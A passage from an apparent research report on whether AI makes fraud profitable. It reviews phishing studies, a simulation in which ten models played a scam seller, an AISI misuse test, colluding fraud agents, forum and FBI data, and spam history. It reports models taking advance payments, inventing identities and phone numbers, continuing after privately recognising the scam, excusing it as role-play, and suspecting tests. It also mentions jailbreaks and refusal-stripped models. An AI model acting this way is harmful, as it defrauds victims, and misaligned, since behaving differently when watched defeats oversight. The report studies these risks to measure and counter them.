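Ethics rules make it hard to test automated spear phishing on real people. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system telephoned people who played company staff and held fictitious data, because extracting real secrets would have been wrong. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants only rated how suspicious they found AI-written emails or real phishing emails, so the study didn't measure how many would have clicked.

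Consent may have biased the click rates in either direction. The students and researchers in the 2024 study had signed up to receive emails, so they were probably more willing to open them. The older volunteers may have become cautious after several odd messages within a few days. The German staff had not individually agreed to take part, but the university had warned them that phishing tests were coming. Their 10 percent click rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary workplace than the 54 percent from 2024, though it may be somewhat low because of the warning.

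None of the experiments tested whether a criminal could deliver such emails in bulk. Heiding and colleagues sent only 101, and the German university set its spam filter to accept email from the researchers' server. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 emails through the university's commercial security systems, the systems flagged one, so the wording apparently contained little that they could detect. But filters can also check the sender, and the researchers note that the sender names they reused would have been enough to identify the campaign.

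Language models can also filter out phishing emails. In the journal version of the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, a model that wrongly flags as many as 15 percent of them could have produced the same result. A filter that hid even 5 percent of legitimate mail would be unusable in most offices.

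The usual reply to these objections is that low success rates are enough when messages cost almost nothing. According to the summary of the voice study, a 5 percent success rate across millions of calls would transform the economics of fraud. Email favours the scammer even more. At the $2.25 wage, an AI email in the economic model costs just under nine cents, so one theft of $136 pays for about 1,550 of them. A human expert's email costs $1.13, so the same theft pays for about 120.

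This reply is right about clicks, but the scammer also pays for emails that are blocked. Suppose an AI email costs four cents, one in ten recipients clicks, and 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment. Filters would then have to stop about seven in eight emails before the scammer lost money on the average email sent. The evidence from the German university suggests that filters judging only the text would not stop that many, though blocking the sender might. If the conversion rate is a tenth of the 2.35 percent marketing figure, the scammer loses money even when nearly every email arrives.

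In the comments on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary of the 2024 experiment, a reader asked why scammers were not already fully exploiting the method. The researchers replied that it was just a matter of time. Another possible explanation is a low conversion rate, which better writing would do little to raise if scammers lack money mules.

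## Simulated scams run by ten commercial models and by teams of agents

Researchers can have one AI model try to defraud another and follow the scam through to the payment, which was not possible in the phishing tests. But these simulations are limited because a model is a poor stand-in for a human victim.

Megan Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, published one such simulation, *I Do Intend to Deliver*, in November 2026. It uses a common fraud in which someone advertises a free item on a site such as Facebook Marketplace, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers.

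### Ten models selling free furniture

Squire instructed ten current models to play someone giving away patio furniture and to get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The fee was $70, or $35 now and $35 on arrival if the buyer hesitated. The instruction used no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters. All four wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery, but they needed different amounts of reassurance:

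- The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money.
- The progressive buyer also wanted delivery within a day or two, on terms that didn't keep changing.
- The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept some protection, such as paying half.
- The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again.

Each model held 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for a total of 1,200. In 737 of them (61 percent) the buyer sent money in advance, usually by the third turn.

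| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Paid, as share of conversations played | Paid, as share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 87% | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 85% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 93% | 83% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 77% | 77% |
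| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 74% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 89% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 22% | 21% |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

(The table leaves out five conversations that settled nothing.)

Squire reports payment as a share of the conversations in which the model played the seller. Kimi had the highest rate, at 93 percent, but this measure leaves out conversations in which the model refused or warned the buyer. Muse scored 89 percent even though it warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations and took money in fewer than half. As a share of all conversations, which is what matters to a scammer, DeepSeek and GLM took payment slightly more often than Kimi.

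### The buyer who wanted a name

The three easier buyers paid in 87 to 92 percent of conversations. The cautious buyer paid most often, almost always after the seller offered to take half the money up front. The offer reassured the buyer, but the scammer still got $35 for nothing.

The guarded buyer paid in only 21 percent of conversations (50 of 236). Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always agreed to payment on delivery. Nemotron and Qwen mostly kept to their terms and lost the buyer. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM invented identities and collected 46 of the 50 payments. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

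The rules confined both sides to the chat, so the buyer could not call the phone numbers the models invented. All 33 were in a range reserved for fiction, and a real buyer who called one would have found out at once that it was fake. But a real scammer could supply a working number, so asking for one protects people only if they call it and the person who answers can be traced.

### When the model recognised the scam

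In 472 conversations, the seller described the deal as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. It then refused or warned the buyer in 194 of them, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money anyway in 133. Sonnet accounted for 65 of those 133 cases, Kimi for 29 and Opus for 25. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and Squire could not check GPT's 90 payments.

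Recognising the scam did help. Buyers paid in 48 percent of the played conversations where the seller had done so, compared with 85 percent of those where the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition.

The study's title comes from Sonnet's reasoning that the deal was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". In its reasoning during one conversation, DeepSeek excused the scam as role-play. Squire concludes that the models should have assessed the buyer's risk rather than their own honesty.

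The instruction never called the deal a scam or told the model that the furniture did not exist. A model that took it literally could suppose that a real seller wanted a fee up front, and requesting one is not fraudulent, even if paying it is unwise. Many of the 737 payments may therefore reflect a failure to spot fraud more than a willingness to commit it, though the invented phone numbers are harder to excuse.

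Buyers lose their money whether the model misses the fraud or recognises it and carries on, and a criminal has no reason to tell the model that the furniture does not exist. But the two failures need different remedies. A model that misses the fraud needs to get better at recognising it, while Sonnet recognised it 105 times in conversations it played and still took the money in 65.

In 130 of the 133 cases, the recognition appeared only in the model's private reasoning. A provider could have caught these cases by scanning that reasoning, but not by filtering the messages, which looked like an ordinary sale.

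The wording of the instruction probably matters a good deal. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), an earlier simulation that paired eight models as scammers and victims, left out OpenAI's GPT series because those models refused at the first turn. GPT-6.1, however, played Squire's seller in all 120 conversations. This may partly be because the models come from different generations, but the earlier study also cast the model as a scammer, while Squire's instruction described a sale.

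### Why counting refusals misjudges safety

Kimi's buyers paid in 99 conversations, compared with 25 for Opus, even though Kimi refused or warned the buyer 13 times and Opus did so seven times. Many safety tests score a model by how often it refuses harmful requests, and by that measure Kimi would rank as safer than Opus.

The difference comes from the 88 conversations in which Opus kept playing the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery. In half of these, it openly declined to follow the script and offered to play an honest seller instead. A buyer who agrees to pay on delivery for furniture that never arrives loses some time but no money. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money.

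This is a better measure, but it can give a model credit for the buyer's caution. All 29 of GPT's agreements to payment on delivery came with the guarded buyer, who did not want to pay on any other terms. GPT took money from the other three types of buyer in all 90 of their conversations. When Squire ran 40 more conversations with GPT set to reason for longer, the easier buyers again paid every time and the guarded buyer never did. Only Opus regularly offered payment on delivery to people who were ready to pay in advance. Of its 88 agreements, 62 were with the three easier types. Grok protected those buyers by refusing every time, and Muse warned them in 32 of 90 conversations.

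A scammer whose agent keeps agreeing to payment on delivery will soon notice that no money is coming in, and will reword the instruction or try another model. Results from a single fixed instruction therefore show how well a model resists a careless scammer, but probably overstate how well it would resist a persistent one.

### What a conversation costs

The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each. At that rate, a single $35 payment would cover roughly 2,300 conversations, so the scammer would recover their cost even if only one person in 2,300 paid. The $18.12 slightly overstates the scammer's costs because it includes the buyer's side. The choice of model makes a bigger difference, since $35 covers about 860 conversations with GPT, the most expensive of the ten, and more than 46,000 with DeepSeek, the cheapest.

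Real people who never pay might talk longer than the simulated buyers did. A model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so a chat four times as long can cost up to 16 times as much. If every conversation ran to Squire's limit of 12 turns, each one might cost up to 24 cents, and the scammer would need about one person in 145 to pay.

Accounts and cash-out would cost far more than the conversations. Squire left out the marketplace listing, the seller's account and the movement of the money. If a payment account in someone else's name costs $50 and lasts for ten payments, it adds $5 per victim. That is about 200 times the 2.5 cents that the simulated conversations cost per payment.

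The sums are also small. An agent would need ten victims a day at $35 each to match the $350 a day that the United States Institute of Peace assumed for a compound worker. Agents would need more than a billion such payments a year to match the $39 billion that the institute estimated for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. This fraud requires little trust from victims, which partly explains why it is easy to automate and why it earns little from each of them.

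### How far the simulated buyers resemble people

The 61 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many people would fall for the scam. Squire told the buyers to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee, and their instructions mentioned a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Models can also behave differently from people. In one conversation, Muse played both the seller and the buyer. The seller interrupted its pitch to warn the buyer not to send money, but the buyer dismissed the warning as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model's instructions. The seller then resumed its pitch, and the buyer paid.

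Because each model played both seller and buyer, a low payment rate could come from an honest seller or a suspicious buyer. Squire plans to separate the two by using the same buyer model throughout. Some models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. They voiced this suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning. Opus and Kimi accounted for most of these, and in several a dummy email address revealed the test.

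The comparison between models is more informative than the payment rates because all ten received the same instruction, but it covers only one scam, in one city and one language.

### Help given to human scammers

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked 14 models to help a human criminal run a romance scam, impersonate a chief executive or steal an identity. Each test consisted of 12 requests that ran from planning to evasion and expansion. The team varied the wording and the type of criminal and collected 20,088 responses. Another model graded how usable each response was on a six-point scale.

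Of these responses, 88.5 percent were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6 percent contained material that a criminal could use immediately.

Mai and colleagues measured what a model can teach or prepare for a criminal, while Squire measured whether it will do the work. A message offering Saturday delivery for $70 would score poorly as criminal advice because it contains nothing new to a scammer, but an agent that writes such messages all day still replaces a worker. Low scores for assistance are therefore reassuring about beginners who lack knowledge, but they have little bearing on a syndicate that already knows how to run a scam and wants to save labour.

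The study gives stronger evidence that safety training has an effect. Two of the 14 models were open-weight models retrained to remove their refusals. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of responses, four times the overall rate. When the requests sounded innocent, one of them, a small Llama model, had the highest predicted usability score, ahead of much larger commercial models. Innocent wording raised scores for every model, by 0.86 points on average.

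Mai and colleagues tried only simple ways around the safeguards, so a determined criminal would probably get more help. They also relied on experts' intuition about what a web search would find. The grading may have been generous in places. One answer about dating profiles scored four out of six for usability even though it told the user to be honest and not to invent a persona.

### Ten agents working as a team

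In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would cooperate on a fraud as the staff of a scam company do. They built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they shared the goal of getting users to transfer money. Their opening posts came from a collection covering 28 kinds of fraud, from fake charities to romance scams.

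The researchers isolated the effect of teamwork by changing only whether the fraudsters could share information and plans in private. DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters and Qwen-2.5-32B played the users.

| | Without private coordination | With private coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users defrauded | 17% | 41% |
| Private conversations that ended in fraud | 35% | 60.2% |

In one example, a lead agent assigned roles to the others, such as a relative or an official, to make a story more believable or urgent. Agents commented on one another's posts, which supported the posts and moved them back up the platform's recommendations. They also approached the same people, so 41 percent of users heard privately from at least two fraudsters, compared with 6 percent when DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters.

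Coordination multiplied the number of victims by 2.4 but the success rate of conversations by only 1.7. The higher success rate alone would have raised the share of users defrauded from 17 percent to about 29 percent, so the team probably also reached more people.

The gain looks too large to be chance, although it rests on one pair of models. The paper reports 11, 12 and 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3 in apparently the same set-up, so results seem to vary by a few points between runs, far less than the 24-point gap. The choice of model to play the victims made a bigger difference than teamwork did, and nobody knows which of these models most resembles a human victim. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudsters, the share of users defrauded fell from 11 percent to 4 percent when a larger Qwen model played the users, and to 1 percent when DeepSeek-V3 played them too.

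Bigger teams were no more efficient. In a run with 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the fraudsters eventually deceived 16.5 percent of users, compared with 18 percent in the small version, so ten times as many agents found about nine times as many victims. Giving ten agents more targets did not reliably produce more victims either. They deceived 12 users out of 100, 15 out of 200 and seven out of 500. An operator who wanted more victims would have to run more agents, which is much cheaper than housing more workers.

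Scam compounds already have this kind of teamwork, so the simulation is better evidence that agents can match it than that they can exceed it. A criminal may not need several agents. The Cambodian network that faked an investment club used ChatGPT to translate every member's lines at once.

Ren and colleagues found that most models almost never refused, even though their instructions openly described a malicious group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the more cautious, refused 0.3 percent of the time. Plain wording therefore can't be the only reason Squire's models complied. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that training a model to refuse questions about fraud did not reliably stop it from acting as a fraudster in a simulation.

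When all users were encouraged to report scams and warn others, the share defrauded by the DeepSeek-V3 team fell from 15 to 2 percent, and the effect was nearly as large when only half took part. Banning suspicious accounts cut that share to 3 percent. Warning labels cut it only to 10 percent, and the team's success rate in private conversations rose slightly, from 45.8 to 50 percent.

### Switching to a more permissive model

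A strict model protects people only if the criminals it refuses to help can't do the same work with another model. Squire reached all ten models through one service, OpenRouter, where a customer can switch models by changing a name in a program. If GPT, Sonnet and Opus had been as strict as Grok, the number of payments in the study would have fallen from 737 to 544. But this would not have affected a scammer already using DeepSeek, which was the cheapest model and took money most often.

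How well refusals protect a society therefore depends less on the average model than on the most permissive model capable of running the scam. Several open-weight models can run a short marketplace scam. For romance scams, *Cheap Date?* found that very small models failed but mid-sized open-weight models succeeded.

The argument assumes that criminals switch models, but many have not. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, and their managers feared surveillance through Chinese models. Running a model on their own machines would remove that fear, but large models need expensive hardware. Most users rent it from a hosting company, which can close accounts just as OpenAI can. Strict commercial models therefore impose some expense and delay on criminals, and the delay helps potential victims more if the alternatives are much weaker.

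Recent estimates put open-weight models about three to eight months behind the best proprietary models. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average gap at four months in May 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December. The estimates differ because they use different tests and models.

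A lag of this size gives little protection against frauds that older models can already run. The agent that won more trust than human partners in the week-long test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Epoch AI scores that model at 142 on its index of general ability. An open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the same score in May 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026. The index does not measure persuasion, but scammers have probably had access to an open-weight model of comparable general ability for a year and a half. Capable models also need less specialized hardware than before. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

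Fraud also seems to need less advanced ability than hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models on cyber tasks. But of the ten models Squire tested, it was the only one that took money from all four types of buyer more than 60 percent of the time.

The lag would matter more for work that agents can't yet do reliably, such as talking a frightened victim into a large transfer. If a closed model became good at this and its maker kept scammers from using it, banks and police would have some months to prepare before open-weight models caught up. AISI says releasing a dangerous open-weight model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because people keep the copies they have downloaded even if the model is withdrawn.

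Driving a syndicate from commercial models to its own hardware also deprives AI companies of the kind of evidence that the Poipet network and Date Bait typed into ChatGPT.

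## How much of today's fraud involves AI

If AI agents had already transformed fraud, criminals' discussions of their tools and victims' reports to the police should show signs of it. The strongest evidence that they haven't comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from underground forums and chat channels, which Hughes and colleagues used in their study.

### How the Cambridge study worked

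The researchers searched the Centre's 100 million posts, which go back more than 15 years, for product names such as "Claude" and for terms such as "vibe coding", which means asking a model in plain language to write a program. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

Software then grouped the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. Two researchers also read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 other discussions.

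The study first appeared in March 2026. A revision extends the data to 10 July 2026 and raises the number of matching threads to 175,290. If all the extra threads date from the seven added months, talk of AI grew from about 2,600 threads a month to about 11,000. Some may be older threads that the Centre collected late, and talk is a poor measure of use, but interest in AI has probably risen a great deal.

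The researchers compared what they read with their two scenarios, the "crime gang in a box" and vibercrime. They expected even the "crime gang in a box" to need some human work, because home-made tools break and the police and technology companies keep changing their defences. Vibercrime could still let a criminal business run with fewer staff.

### What the criminals were doing with AI

Most of what the researchers found was closer to vibercrime. Up to late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, such as WormGPT. Forum users asked for free access and speculated about the products, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT.

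Criminals used AI mainly for work that already relied on volume. They used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising money, run social media bots and write bulk messages. Some used it in romance fraud and in the related trade of selling sexual chats while posing as someone else. A few of these sellers used AI to talk to more customers at once, and others used it to make a small number of conversations more convincing. One answered messages in a cloned voice, which he said helped people trust him.

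The researchers found almost no discussion of agents that could run a criminal business by managing its servers or cashing out its takings. In 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming, and some began using agents for dull administrative work. Many announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it.

When a criminal method works, someone on these forums usually soon sells a tool or a tutorial for it, so silence on a forum is meaningful. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough in automated crime would have produced such a market, and they could not find one.

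### Six stages of a criminal innovation

To explain why so many experiments come to nothing, the study borrows a six-stage account from a 2021 paper by Ross Anderson and three co-authors, who argued that cybercriminals adopt technology much as start-up companies do:

1. Preconditions make the new crime possible.
2. Newcomers have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or equipment.
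3. Those who succeed compete to find a way of making the crime bigger.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth.
5. Growth continues only where defenders are absent or their efforts fail.
6. Saturation sets a hard limit, for example when too many criminals compete for the same victims.

AI-run romance fraud has passed the first two stages and has an obvious way to grow, but money mules and extraction are its bottlenecks. The forum data add the most information about the last two stages.

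From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks, ways of making a model ignore its restrictions, had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even restrictions people can get around add enough cost and delay to hold back mass production. This is good evidence that safeguards hinder beginners, but safeguards matter less to a scammer who only wants a message translated, since that request needs no jailbreak.

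Forum users complained of falling income, a sign of saturation. They said some potential romance-scam victims now talked to companion chatbots instead, and the rest had grown suspicious of anything automated. Several users advised offering real human conversation at a higher price.

Herley's formula can be used to estimate how much saturation could reduce a scammer's profit. In the earlier invented example, sending a plausible message to 100,000 people earns a profit of about $197,000 when each conversation costs $0.50. If competition and suspicion cut the share of people who would pay by 90%, profit falls to about $17,500, even though each conversation still costs $0.50. The scammer would then have to reach about 11 times as many people to earn the original profit, which would make people even more suspicious.

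High-value fraud shows no sign of having reached that limit. Among Americans aged 60 and over, reported losses to investment fraud nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion.

### What the forums leave out

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so they attract beginners and small traders rather than organised syndicates. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data give little direct insight into commercial fraud, and suggest that more professional groups may be carrying out the activity that defenders report.

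The market missing from the Cambridge study exists elsewhere. Sellers of the Telegram bot for romance scammers and of the KT and 007TG software dealt largely with Chinese speakers, while the study's search terms were product names and English words. The study could therefore have missed almost all of a thriving trade in AI tools for scam compounds.

The sample also leaned towards AI coding and hacking. Of the 3,203 threads the researchers read closely, 2,603 were picked by a language model they had asked to look for talk of those subjects. The other 600 came from random or topic-based samples. The researchers warn that the coding threads alone would have been misleading, and the other samples revealed how much of the activity involved money-making schemes. Their conclusion about hacking is therefore based on much more reading than their conclusion about fraud.

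The data end in July 2026, so they can't show what criminals have done with agents released since then. Hughes and colleagues also warn that if AI puts skilled programmers out of work, some may turn to fraud, a danger that has little to do with what agents can do. They think this could become AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2 percent) were related to AI, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3 percent) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

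The share varies by type of crime:

| Crime | Complaints related to AI | Losses related to AI | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
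| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.)

AI-related complaints involve almost twice the average loss, mostly because the mix of crimes is different. Investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is 22 percent higher when the complaint mentions AI, while in romance fraud it is 24 percent lower.

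The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence, so a victim has to suspect AI and mention it. Few victims are in a position to do so. AI translation can leave no visible trace in a message, and in the week-long test by Gressel and colleagues, nearly all the volunteers who suspected they were dealing with a program decided they were wrong. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

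The same definition can also overcount. An investment scam that advertises an AI trading program would qualify even if a person wrote every message. Victims may also wrongly blame AI, since listeners in the telephone experiment often failed to recognise human voices as human. The undercount is probably much larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

The true share depends heavily on what "involves AI" means. In 2025, Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to Southeast Asian groups that use forced labour. Insiders at these groups describe using AI every day. If all of those frauds included some AI translation or editing, AI would have been involved in at least 34 percent of all reported losses, eight times the share the FBI reports. Yet most of that money might have been lost anyway, because the same groups were stealing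 billions before they had language models.

### Why rising losses don't show that AI caused them

Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if no losses in 2024 had involved AI, the $893 million would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The actual change in losses involving AI is unknown because the FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years, and its 2025 annual report was the first with a section on AI (*Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, HSToday).

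The longer record does not fit a simple story about AI either:

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

(These totals cover all internet crime reported to the FBI, so they differ from the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that C4ADS gave for 2024.)

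In percentage terms, losses grew fastest in the two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect. But the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't rule out a contribution from AI.

Changes other than AI could also explain the rise in reported losses. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion, or 54 percent of the losses in 2025. They also include 74 percent of the AI-related losses, so most of that money could be attributed to either AI or cryptocurrency. Victims may also be reporting fraud more often.

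Fraud losses have moved in different directions in countries with access to the same AI models. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites a 33 percent yearly rise in British losses, but a fall in Singapore's losses in 2025, to about $721 million. Other factors in Singapore outweighed any losses AI added.

Careless attribution can overstate AI's role in fraud. Cryptocurrency scams of all kinds received at least $14 billion in 2025, according to Asia Times. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole $14 billion to scams that used AI.

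### INTERPOL's claim about profit

INTERPOL says in its assessment that AI-enabled fraud schemes "are estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than others. In the press release announcing the assessment, INTERPOL (2026) left out "estimated" and stated the ratio as a fact. INTERPOL cites only one source for the ratio, a blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

Chainalysis found that scams linked to AI vendors took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. These figures are revenue, and profit would depend on what each operation spent. If the AI-linked operation spent $2.8 million on staff, advertising and laundering and the other spent $200,000, the AI-linked operation would make $400,000 in profit and the other would make $519,000.

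The comparison also can't show that AI raised the revenue. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis used data on known scammers who had bought AI tools with traceable cryptocurrency payments. Large, well-organised groups can more easily afford such tools, so they may have bought them because they were already successful. The other group probably includes many scammers who used a free chatbot or paid by card, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate that effect.

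Transfer counts suggest that the AI-linked operations were simply bigger. They received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. That is nine times as many transfers for 4.5 times the revenue, so if both kinds of operation lasted equally long, each transfer to an AI-linked scam was worth about half as much. The Next Web infers that these scams reached more people and converted more of them, but calculating a conversion rate requires the number of people contacted, which payment records don't include.

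INTERPOL also states that AI agents can carry out entire fraud schemes on their own. Its description includes breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom. This is extortion by hacking, which is quite different from persuading a victim to make a payment. INTERPOL cites one Anthropic report as an example. A case like this can show that such extortion is possible, but not how common it is or whether an agent can run a romance scam from start to finish.

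The police data in the assessment do not help separate AI from other causes. Fraud-related notices and other alerts that member countries sent through INTERPOL rose by 54 percent between 2024 and 2025. INTERPOL cites this increase as evidence of both the scale of the crisis and better cooperation between police forces. Its estimate of $442 billion in worldwide losses comes from an outside group, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, and its forecast of a sharp rise in fraud is based on what member countries said they expect.

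The forecast could still be right. INTERPOL sees cases that never reach a public forum, and its account of criminals selling one another cloned voices and chatbots agrees with other evidence. But the 4.5 ratio is not a good measure of what AI adds to a scam.

### Measurements that would settle the question

A better count would start with scammers' records, since victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. Police could take a random sample of chats from seized computers and match them with the logs of translation programs and AI services. They would need to record separately whether AI translated a message, suggested a reply or held the conversation alone. A sample of about 1,000 chats would estimate the share involving each use to within roughly three percentage points, though only for the kinds of operation whose computers police seize.

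Researchers could test whether AI increases scams' income by tracking the same scams over time. Chainalysis already has much of the necessary data, because it can see when a scam first paid an AI vendor and how much victims sent before and after. Suppose a scam's monthly income rose from $100,000 to $200,000 after it bought an AI tool, while the income of similar scams that had not yet bought the tool rose from $100,000 to $160,000. The tool would then account for about $40,000 of the $100,000 increase. This estimate would be too high if scammers tend to buy AI tools when they are about to expand anyway.

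Investigators could test whether AI agents are replacing people by dividing a compound's takings by the number of workers found there and comparing the result with the present rough figure of $130,000 per worker a year. If agents were taking over the conversations, takings per worker should rise steeply and advertisements for chat workers should become rarer. The evidence so far suggests that demand for workers remains strong. INTERPOL reports new scam centres in the Middle East and North Africa, West Africa and Central America.

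Syndicates can now use AI to write to victims in Norwegian or Polish without anyone who speaks those languages, which allows another test. If AI is expanding fraud, losses should have risen faster in countries whose languages few fraudsters speak than in English-speaking ones, after adjusting for changes in how many victims report fraud and how well banks block payments.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for AI services that get around a model's restrictions, to see whether safeguards are working. A rising price would mean the restrictions were becoming harder to avoid, as long as demand had not risen too.

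## Email spam and the banks behind it

Email spam was an automated and often dishonest trade long before language models existed, and each extra message cost almost nothing to send. Yet Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide. The scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which rely on human workers, take in nearly 200 times as much, by the United States Institute of Peace's estimate. Three studies from 2008 to 2012 show what limited spam.

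### What 350 million emails sold

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues tampered with a working spam operation to measure how often spam led to a sale. The spammers remotely controlled a network of infected computers called the Storm botnet. Some of these computers relayed orders to the others, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and let Storm use them as relays. They then changed the links in emails that Storm would have sent anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

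The largest campaign advertised a pharmacy. Another offered an electronic postcard, which was really a program for infecting more computers.

| | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy got one purchase attempt for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 attempted orders would have come to $2,731.88 over 26 days. The copied site showed an error at checkout instead of taking payment, so some of the orders might have fallen through. The researchers estimated the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day, because their machines handled about 1.5 percent of Storm. Joshua Corman of IBM had put Storm's spam income at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

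Botnet owners reportedly charged a little under $80 to send a million emails. At this success rate, a spammer who rented the service would have paid nearly $1,000 for each $100 sale. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves.

About 8 percent of visitors to the postcard site ran the free program, but only 0.27 percent of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. The pharmacy's rate is below 0.6 percent, the lowest conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from lawful marketing for their phishing model. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in other contexts, and ordering pills is different from falling for a phishing email. But they measured real spam, and their results suggest that the phishing model's central figure of 2.35 percent may be too high.

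### What filters achieved

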